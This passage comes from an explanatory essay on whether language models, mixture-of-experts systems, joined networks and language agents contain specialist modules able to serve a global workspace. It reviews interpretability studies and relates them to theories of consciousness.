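In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a language model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied attribution patching after every training step. They used 14 tasks: eight in language, four in physical reasoning and two in social reasoning. They tracked the most important 1% of neurons for each task and calculated the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the size of one set, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Han and colleagues.

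Their main results concern two language tasks that require a noun to agree with "this" or "these". One uses regular plurals such as "boys" and the other irregular plurals such as "axes". Before training, the two tasks shared about 15% of their most important neurons, compared with 1% for random sets. A third task followed the same grammatical rule but put an adjective before the noun, as in "these bad dishes". It shared only about 3% with either of the others.

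An untrained network cannot have specialists for grammar, so the initial overlap probably arises because similar sentences activate similar neurons even when the weights are random. This overlap resembles the small initial biases in Karmiloff-Smith's account, which give some circuits an advantage before experience has shaped them.

The overlap between the two tasks then rose in two sudden jumps, the first about 20 steps into training and the second at about step 80, when it passed 50%. After the first jump, the overlap in one of the two training runs fell to 19% before recovering to 30%. Neurons also kept entering and leaving the shared set. In the other run, 2,303 neurons belonged to the set at some point, but only 165 were members after both jumps.

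Physical and social reasoning showed no such jumps. Except briefly, physical tasks shared about as many neurons with tasks in other domains as with each other. The model was not yet learning to do these tasks, so Li and Li suggest that specialization appears only in domains that a network is learning. This would fit the GPT-2 result, but both models are small, and neither could do the reasoning tasks.

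Li and Li also rejected eight possible explanations of how the shared set forms. For example, the weights of the neurons for the adjective task changed by about as much as those of the shared set, even though these neurons received less than half as much gradient, probably because the training method rescales each weight's steps. This rules out the explanation that the shared set kept those neurons from learning by depriving them of gradient. The shared set also did not form in one layer and then move to another.

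The study covers only two runs of one small model and at most 165 training steps, whereas a full training run for this model takes 143,000. The study also provides more evidence about how two similar language tasks came to share neurons than about how language separated from anything else.

Zhou and colleagues followed three families of language models over much longer periods. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing between saved versions of a model during the initial training on large amounts of text, but hardly changed during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Most of the specialization in a finished chatbot therefore probably forms while it is learning to predict text.

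### Why training might separate tasks

A brain can save energy by using only a few neurons for each task, but the training of the six language models did not reward inactive neurons. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that specialization arises because it prevents interference. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar and work out both a suspect's motives and the path of a bullet, all at once. If the same neurons did all of this, the computations could disrupt one another, and a change during training that improved one ability might damage another.

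This is much the same explanation as the one for the simulated drones, whose networks separated tasks when training required several at once. Li and Li object that interference cannot be the origin of the pattern because some of the pattern exists before learning. But an overlap between two similar tasks in a random network does not explain most of the pattern, and interference could still account for what happens later. Nobody has yet tested this in a large language model by varying the interference and measuring the effect on specialization.

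Experiments on small networks show that other pressures can produce specialization. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network on five arithmetic rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). During training, they penalized the total size of the weights, which drives many weights to zero. They then silenced each weight in turn to see which rules the network computed less accurately, and calculated a score that is higher when weights matter for fewer rules. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, the score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one.

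The first layer stayed mostly shared even under a strong penalty, perhaps because all the rules start from the same two numbers. A penalty on the *squares* of the weights, which makes weights smaller but rarely zero, produced much less specialization. Language models are usually trained with something closer to this second penalty, so sparse weights are probably not the main reason for their specialization.

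Discouraging long connections can have a similar effect. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each unit of a small network a position in space and penalized long connections. The network had to move an agent around a grid. As the penalty increased, one part of the network came to control horizontal movement and another vertical movement, though the agent became somewhat less successful. When the agent had to go to a particular key, both parts still used the information about which key it was, because both needed it.

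Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, instead penalized a network if the activity of one group of units revealed much about the activity of another. The groups developed different functions. This division appeared in the units' activity before the strengths of their connections, so looking for clusters of connections could miss early specialization.

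Competition between groups of neurons may also cause specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and let only the most active group respond to each image. They trained the network to make clear choices between groups and to use all the groups about equally, but did not specify which images should go to which group. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The classifier's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

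The same study compared this with a method that only encourages connections to form clusters. The clusters lowered accuracy and did not acquire distinct roles. In another comparison, all the groups stayed active during training and still developed preferences for certain classes, but they came to depend on each other and did not work well alone. A group can therefore respond selectively without being able to do its job independently.

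These experiments show that sparsity, short connections and competition can produce specialization, but not what produced it in the six language models, which were trained without these deliberate pressures.

### Units and circuits with several uses

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the usual explanation, superposition. A network needs to represent more features of text than it has neurons, so it represents each feature by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This causes little confusion as long as features that share neurons rarely occur together. Anderson made a similar point about animals, which rarely face all their problems at once.

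Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how concepts are spread over neurons in 12 language models. They tested how well they could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, from the activity of a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in models that use only some of their parts for each word, whereas in ordinary models a single neuron often did poorly and adding more improved the results.

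The spread of concepts over several neurons in ordinary models is compatible with Han and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. A neuron can respond to many features of a text and still have a large effect on the answer in only a few tasks. The 46 tasks also cover a small part of what a language model can do, so a neuron that seems to specialize in arithmetic may have some other use that nobody tested.

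A language model can also use the same circuit in different contexts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added numbers. One component was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same component was active when the model worked out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, so the model again had to add a 9 and a 6, although the text contained no explicit addition problem.

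The network that Csordás and colleagues studied did not reuse its adder in this way, possibly because it received the two pairs of numbers at separate inputs with separate weights. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so an addition circuit learned at one position is available at every other.

Reuse of this kind is compatible with specialization. A specialist in addition should work wherever addition is needed, in citations as well as in sums. A circuit that contributed to both addition and something unrelated, such as judging whether a person feels proud, would be better evidence against specialization. The overlap among the top 5% of neurons suggests that unrelated tasks share some neurons, but it does not show that those neurons do the same thing in both tasks.

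### Experts that designers separated

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has a number of small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. Using only a few experts at a time reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Designers usually train the router to use all the experts about equally often, but they do not assign subjects to the experts.

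*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no obvious link between the subject of a text and the experts its model used. The model used its experts in almost the same proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. In computer code, however, the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts.

Reports on several other models did find that texts on different subjects activate different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral is an exception because its experts probably began as copies of one network. They also explain that experts need not match subjects because a router scores each expert by multiplying the model's internal representation of a token by a matrix of weights, so tokens with similar representations go to similar sets of experts. Two texts on different subjects may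 have similar representations, and one word may have different representations in different contexts. In one model, the first layer sent "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, while later layers sent it to different ones.

Researchers who have studied the experts disagree about what each one does. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Lasy and colleagues think each expert handles a collection of unrelated things. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average. They would have fallen into one group if each expert had a single subject, and into nearly 17 if the features had been random.

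In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a tidier division among the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They broke a layer's output down into about a million features and calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. In the three layers they studied, between 85% and 93% of the features came mainly from one or two experts. In the layer they interpreted in detail, the experts fell into 11 broad domains, such as mathematics and code, and divided each domain further. For example, one expert dealt mainly with Java and another with web page code.

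The two results conflict less than they appear to. The studies used different models, and Lasy and colleagues asked what leads the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues asked what the expert adds once chosen. An expert might receive tokens for many reasons but make a noticeable difference to only some of those tokens. The labelling method may also matter, because Zhuo and colleagues had a language model sort the experts into domains from short descriptions, which could make an expert seem more coherent than it is.

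Zhou and colleagues examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models and selected the most important 6.25% for each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. But neurons for different kinds of text often belonged to the same expert, so the division into experts did not match the division into subjects.

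But for each kind of text, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons that mattered only for that kind, and together these experts contained 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to send each kind of text to the experts that were rich in its neurons. This could explain why some researchers find subject specialists and others do not, since an expert can be partly specialized in medicine while much of what it does concerns something else.

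Designers can make the two kinds of division match more closely. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) describes a training objective that makes the choice of experts differ more between subjects. In the experiments of *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training spread each task over many experts, with or without a penalty for using them unequally. When training also rewarded the router for separating the tasks, each task went mostly to one expert. The models with and without clear subject experts were about equally accurate, so a model can do several tasks well without giving each its own expert, even when it has enough experts to do so.

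## Which parts of trained AI systems could serve as a workspace's specialists

A network may contain specialized neurons or experts but have no workspace for them to exchange information with. To judge whether such parts could serve as a workspace's specialists, we need to know what they do, what they send and receive, and in what sense they are fixed. The last question matters because parts of an AI system can be fixed in ways Fodor did not have in mind.

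### Three senses of "fixed"

Designers decide a network's layout, including which parts are separate, before training. The layout resembles innate structure because it precedes any experience, but it usually doesn't determine what each part will do. When Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer into blocks of neurons, they chose the blocks' positions, and training determined which pictures each block handled. In one version, training also adjusted the width of each block within a fixed total. Fodor's innate specification, by contrast, covers a module's function as well as its position.

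After training, developers usually freeze the weights. A frozen language model still responds differently to different texts because its activity depends on its input. But conversations do not change its long-term connections, as Dehaene and Naccache point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A frozen model's structure is therefore learned but does not change in use. It stays the same because developers stopped training it, unlike Fodor's modules, which resist relearning because their structure was never learned.

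A prompt or program can also fix a part's role. The same frozen model can rate the importance of a memory in one call and write a plan in the next. Somebody writes such a role and can change it by editing a sentence. The role is not innate, and the model need not have learned it as a separate skill. In Fodor's terms, the part is assembled, since it consists of a general-purpose model, an instruction and perhaps a store of text.

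Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, changes its weights again. Specialized neurons may survive this, since later training hardly changed which neurons mattered most in the language models that Zhou and colleagues followed. Communication between specialists is easier to disrupt, because fine-tuning a network can change the code that a workspace has learned to translate. Specialists that exchange English sentences mostly avoid this problem, because English stays the same when the weights change.

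### Groups of neurons in one language model

Han and colleagues found groups of neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning. These are the least deliberately made candidates, since nobody designed the groups. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes these numbers as input, computes a result and adds it to the stream. A neuron therefore receives what earlier layers have added and sends its own output to later ones.

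In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the residual stream behaves like a workspace in several of Anthropic's Claude models. The residual stream as a whole is not a workspace, because every layer writes to it without having to compete. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity most increases, on average over 1,000 texts, the model's tendency to produce that token immediately or later. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, about 25 of these patterns were typically active at once and accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

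In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Removing the most active J-space patterns had little effect on the model's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, but severely impaired reasoning that required unspoken intermediate steps.

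These results are better evidence of a workspace than of specialists. Gurnee and colleagues found "no obviously separable input processors" and did not show that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated modules. Dehaene and Naccache, however, write in their commentary that a separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace appears with training. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and integration. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that language models lack modularity.

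That last claim is too strong, because ablation had quite selective effects on the models that Han and colleagues studied. But neither they nor Gurnee and colleagues tested whether, for example, the neurons for physical reasoning write to the J-space or read from it.

Another difficulty is that information passes through the layers in only one direction. In the brain, a workspace can send information back to the specialist that supplied it. In a language model, a neuron that has contributed to the J-space cannot receive the result during the same pass. A group spread over several layers might still do both, with its earlier members sending information and its later members receiving it. This is possible for the groups that Han and colleagues found, which lie mostly in the middle and later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space is active from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly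 before the end.

Some evidence suggests that contents compete. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a numerical blend of two countries' names. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about the layer where the J-space becomes active, it settled on one country or the other. Both countries came from the same input, however, so this was not a competition between two specialists.

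Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The J-space existed before this training, but its contents changed. When the finished model read a user's message, its J-space contained the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety. Further training can evidently change what a workspace contains without rebuilding it.

### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

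An expert receives the list of numbers that represents the current token, if the router selects that expert. It computes a new list, and the model adds up the results of the selected experts:

output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E₁(x) is one selected expert's output for x, and p₁ is the weight the router gives that expert. The sum goes back into the residual stream, where later layers can read it. The other experts in that layer receive nothing.

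A mixture-of-experts model reverses the order of events in a workspace. Workspace specialists process their inputs first, and their results then compete for access to the workspace. A router selects experts before they have computed anything, and the model then combines their results instead of choosing between them. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a similar objection. It accepts that the experts are differentiated but finds no limited workspace that admits one content and broadcasts it back to them.

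Single experts may also be too small to be specialists. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested whether a group of experts could do a job without the rest by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history. An ordinary model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy with a quarter of its experts and about 15 with an eighth.

In a model called EMO, all tokens from the same document had to use experts from a shared pool during training. Documents usually stay on one subject, so experts that handled the same subject came to work together, although nobody labelled the subjects. EMO's performance fell by only about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts, and by about 3 points when it kept an eighth. The full model performed about as well as an ordinary one. A group of experts can therefore become a fairly independent specialist if training encourages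 it.

Ordinary training seems to produce few such groups. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model. They chose 16 experts for each of six subjects, three of them languages, and disabled one group at a time. A group counted as a module if disabling it damaged its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other subject.

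Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Disabling it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 8.2 to 49. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts, but on another, disabling it also harmed performance on Arabic. Disabling the mathematics group lowered scores on general reasoning too, although those tests were small.

### Separately trained networks with a shared latent space

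In VanRullen and Kanai's design, each specialist is a trained network with its own latent space, a layer whose activity represents the main features of the network's input. Attention selects one network's latent pattern and copies it into a shared latent space, and the system immediately translates it into the code that each of the other networks uses in its own latent space.

In 2021, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues also proposed connecting neural modules through a shared workspace instead of in pairs. Ten modules would need 45 two-way links to communicate in pairs, but only ten through a workspace.

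*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a 2025 system that learned to translate between frozen vision and language networks through a shared workspace. Frozen networks suit this well because their codes do not change while the workspace learns them. The same paper describes a 2026 design, the Global Key-Value Workspace, which adds an explicit workspace to pretrained language models.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) proposes a controller that passes information from a vision network to a language network and calls on an audio network if necessary. These networks would probably make good specialists. But the controller sends information to whichever network needs it next, whereas broadcast would make it available to all of them at once.

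A network that receives a broadcast may still not use it. He and Wu (2026) investigated this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* with AFGW, a language model with only 6.9 million parameters. They trained its modules together but decided in advance which facts each module could read. One module reads who is holding each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. In each of four rounds, the modules send messages that compete for the workspace, and every module receives a weighted mixture of them.

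AFGW answered 98% of such questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered its accuracy on them by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on questions that needed only one module's facts by at most 2.3 points. These results do not show whether the module that stores people's locations looked up the holder of the football or only passed on a location already in the message.

He and Wu distinguished these possibilities by transplanting a message from another story into the original one. In the original story, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the other story, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. After the transplant, a module that ignores the message should output "room" as the football's location, and one that passes on the other story's answer should output "kitchen". A module that uses the message to identify Bill as the holder,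 then retrieves his location from its own records, should output "hospital". AFGW gave this third kind of answer in 97% of cases.

Other workspace models did worse on this test. One hardly used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, but one combined the message with its own facts while the other just passed on an answer. Parts connected to a workspace therefore act as its specialists only if they learn to use what it sends.

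### The modules of a language agent

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their design on agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each of those agents stores its observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in a single file. Since everything enters the file, nothing has to compete for entry, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not think these agents are conscious. They propose replacing the file with a central workspace and three modules, which would work as follows:

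1. The perception module receives observations and rates how relevant each is likely to be.
2. At the same time, the belief module rates the importance of the agent's beliefs and draws conclusions from them. The desire-and-plan module rates desires and derives more general ones.
3. A competition function selects 50 items. Ten are the most relevant observations, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, recency and relevance to the current situation.
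4. The workspace uses the selected items to decide which observations to store, make coherent plans and choose an action.
5. It sends new beliefs to the belief module and revised plans to the desire-and-plan module, and informs both of what the agent has done.

Suppose the agent plans to bake a cake and observes that the egg box is empty. If the observation and the plan both enter the workspace, the workspace can add a shopping trip to the plan and send the belief module the information that there are no eggs.

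The workspace sends nothing back to the perception module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions allow this, but it means the module supplies the workspace without being one of its specialists. The workspace could easily send it the current plan, and the module could then give an egg box a higher rating when the agent was about to bake.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the presence of a workspace in a language model alone as "debated", but an agent as "closer" to having one if its perception, planning and action modules share a memory buffer.

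### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five conditions that remain if specialists need not be innate.

| Condition | Neuron groups | Experts | Joined networks | Agent's modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct competence | Partly: ablation is selective for the most important neurons, but tasks share many others | Partly: a few groups have one, and special training can produce more | Yes: a vision network cannot do a language network's job | Disputed: they have different stores and instructions, but may use the same model |
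| Parallel work | Yes: neurons in a layer compute at the same time | Yes: the selected experts in a layer compute at the same time | Yes: each network can process its own input | Yes: a computer can run several calls at once |
| Output competes for the workspace | Unclear: contents compete for the J-space, but nobody has traced them to particular groups | No: the router chooses experts before they compute | Yes: attention selects among their outputs | Yes: the competition function selects 50 items |
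| Use of broadcasts | Partly: later neurons can read the J-space, but earlier ones cannot | Partly: later experts can read earlier results, but only if the router selects them | Possible: AFGW's modules do, but those of some similar models do not | Two do: the perception module receives nothing |
| Stability | Yes, while the weights are frozen | Yes, while the weights are frozen | Yes, unless one network's code changes | Yes: they exchange English sentences, though a new prompt can change a role |

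Joined networks are the strongest candidates, provided they learn to use the broadcast. Ordinary experts are the weakest, mainly because they have no workspace to exchange information with. The language agent does well on everything except distinct competence, where the result depends on how we count its modules.

### One model in three roles

If the agent uses one frozen language model for everything, it may have three specialists, or only one that does three jobs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would not matter for their purposes whether the agent used one model, several models or some hand-written algorithms.

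Their view of beliefs and desires supports counting three. They hold that a stored sentence's role in the agent's reasoning and planning makes it a belief or a desire. "There is cake in the kitchen" can be something the agent thinks is true or something it wants to make true. The same model may process the sentence in both cases, but the program uses it differently.

The modules also have separate stores, much like the private databases of Fodor's modules. A call to the belief module has no access to the agent's desires unless the workspace supplies them. In AFGW, the answer depended on which facts the receiving module had, so a separate store can change what a module contributes.

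Modules that share a model also do not have to take turns using it. In a brain, two tasks that need the same representation for different contents can disrupt each other. A computer can run three copies of a model at once, with the same weights but separate activity, so the copies do not interfere with one another.

One argument for counting the agent's modules as a single specialist is that nearly all of their skill is in the model they share. The belief module and the desire-and-plan module have different information in their prompts and stores, but if someone swapped these, each module would do the other's job. Baars's syntax processor could not take over from vision in this way.

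Modules that call the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If the model has wrongly learned that a poisonous mushroom is edible, the perception module may classify the mushroom as harmless, the belief module may infer that it is food, and the planner may produce a plan to cook it. Specialists trained separately would be more likely to disagree, and the workspace could detect the contradiction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that one purpose of a workspace is to correct errors, but agreement between three calls to one model is poor evidence that any of them is right. Giving the modules different stores and prompts might make their errors less alike, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present only a design and have no measurements of this.

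Selectively damaging the shared model could help settle the matter. Deleting the agent's beliefs would be less informative, because the way the program stores them already guarantees that this would impair the belief module and leave the desires intact. Researchers could find the neurons that matter most for each module's job, disable one set during all three kinds of call, and compare the results with the effect of disabling the same number of random neurons. If disabling one set impaired planning but not the other two jobs, and disabling another had the reverse effect, the prompts would be using different parts of the model. If all three jobs got worse together, the agent would have one specialist in three roles.

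The neurons that Han and colleagues found are specialized by subject, whereas the agent's modules differ by role. The belief module and the planner both need to reason about people and objects. Disabling the neurons for social reasoning might therefore impair every module's reasoning about people but leave its reasoning about objects intact. In that case, the model would contain specialists, but not the three that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe.

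This test would need several measures, because Salomone and colleagues reached different verdicts depending on the texts, the kind of score and the statistical standard. Even a clear result would not show whether a damaged part had computed an answer or only passed it on. A transplant like the one in AFGW could help distinguish the two, and it would be easier in a language agent because researchers could read and rewrite the messages.

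The three modules seem to have distinct competences only in a weak sense. Each has its own store, so it can supply something the others lack, but none has a skill of its own. An agent that used a separately trained model for each module would much more plausibly have three specialists, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design allows this.

### Specialists, workspaces and consciousness

A system can have suitable specialists without having a workspace. EMO's groups of experts can do useful work independently, but nothing selects one group's result and broadcasts it to the rest. Claude's J-space, by contrast, behaves in many ways like a workspace, but it is unclear which parts of the model are its specialists.

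Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate several claims about the J-space. They find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, in which earlier contents influence what enters next. The claim that this stream is a workspace in the traditional sense goes further, because such a workspace also coordinates specialized modules and broadcasts to all of them.

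A system could also have both specialists and a workspace without being conscious. AFGW has modules that compete for a workspace and use what it broadcasts, but few people would think a tiny model that answers questions about footballs is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this the small model objection. They are sympathetic to it and consider further conditions, such as being able to think, being an agent or having a point of view, that might exclude very simple systems. They argue that language agents either meet these conditions or could easily be made to.

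A commenter on *[Linkpost] A Case for AI Consciousness* proposes a more specific condition, that the system be able to represent its observations as concepts and recognize that a concept applies to itself. The commenter thinks the Smallville agents may already meet it.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that information entering the workspace is the same thing as its becoming conscious, so they see no further question about experience. They still urge caution about Claude, which has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and almost no activity of its own between inputs. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether any language model has experiences. They raise the possibility that experience requires particular kinds of specialist, such as ones for emotion or for sensing the condition of one's own body. If so, a workspace whose specialists handle only text and pictures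 might not be enough, whether those specialists were learned or innate.
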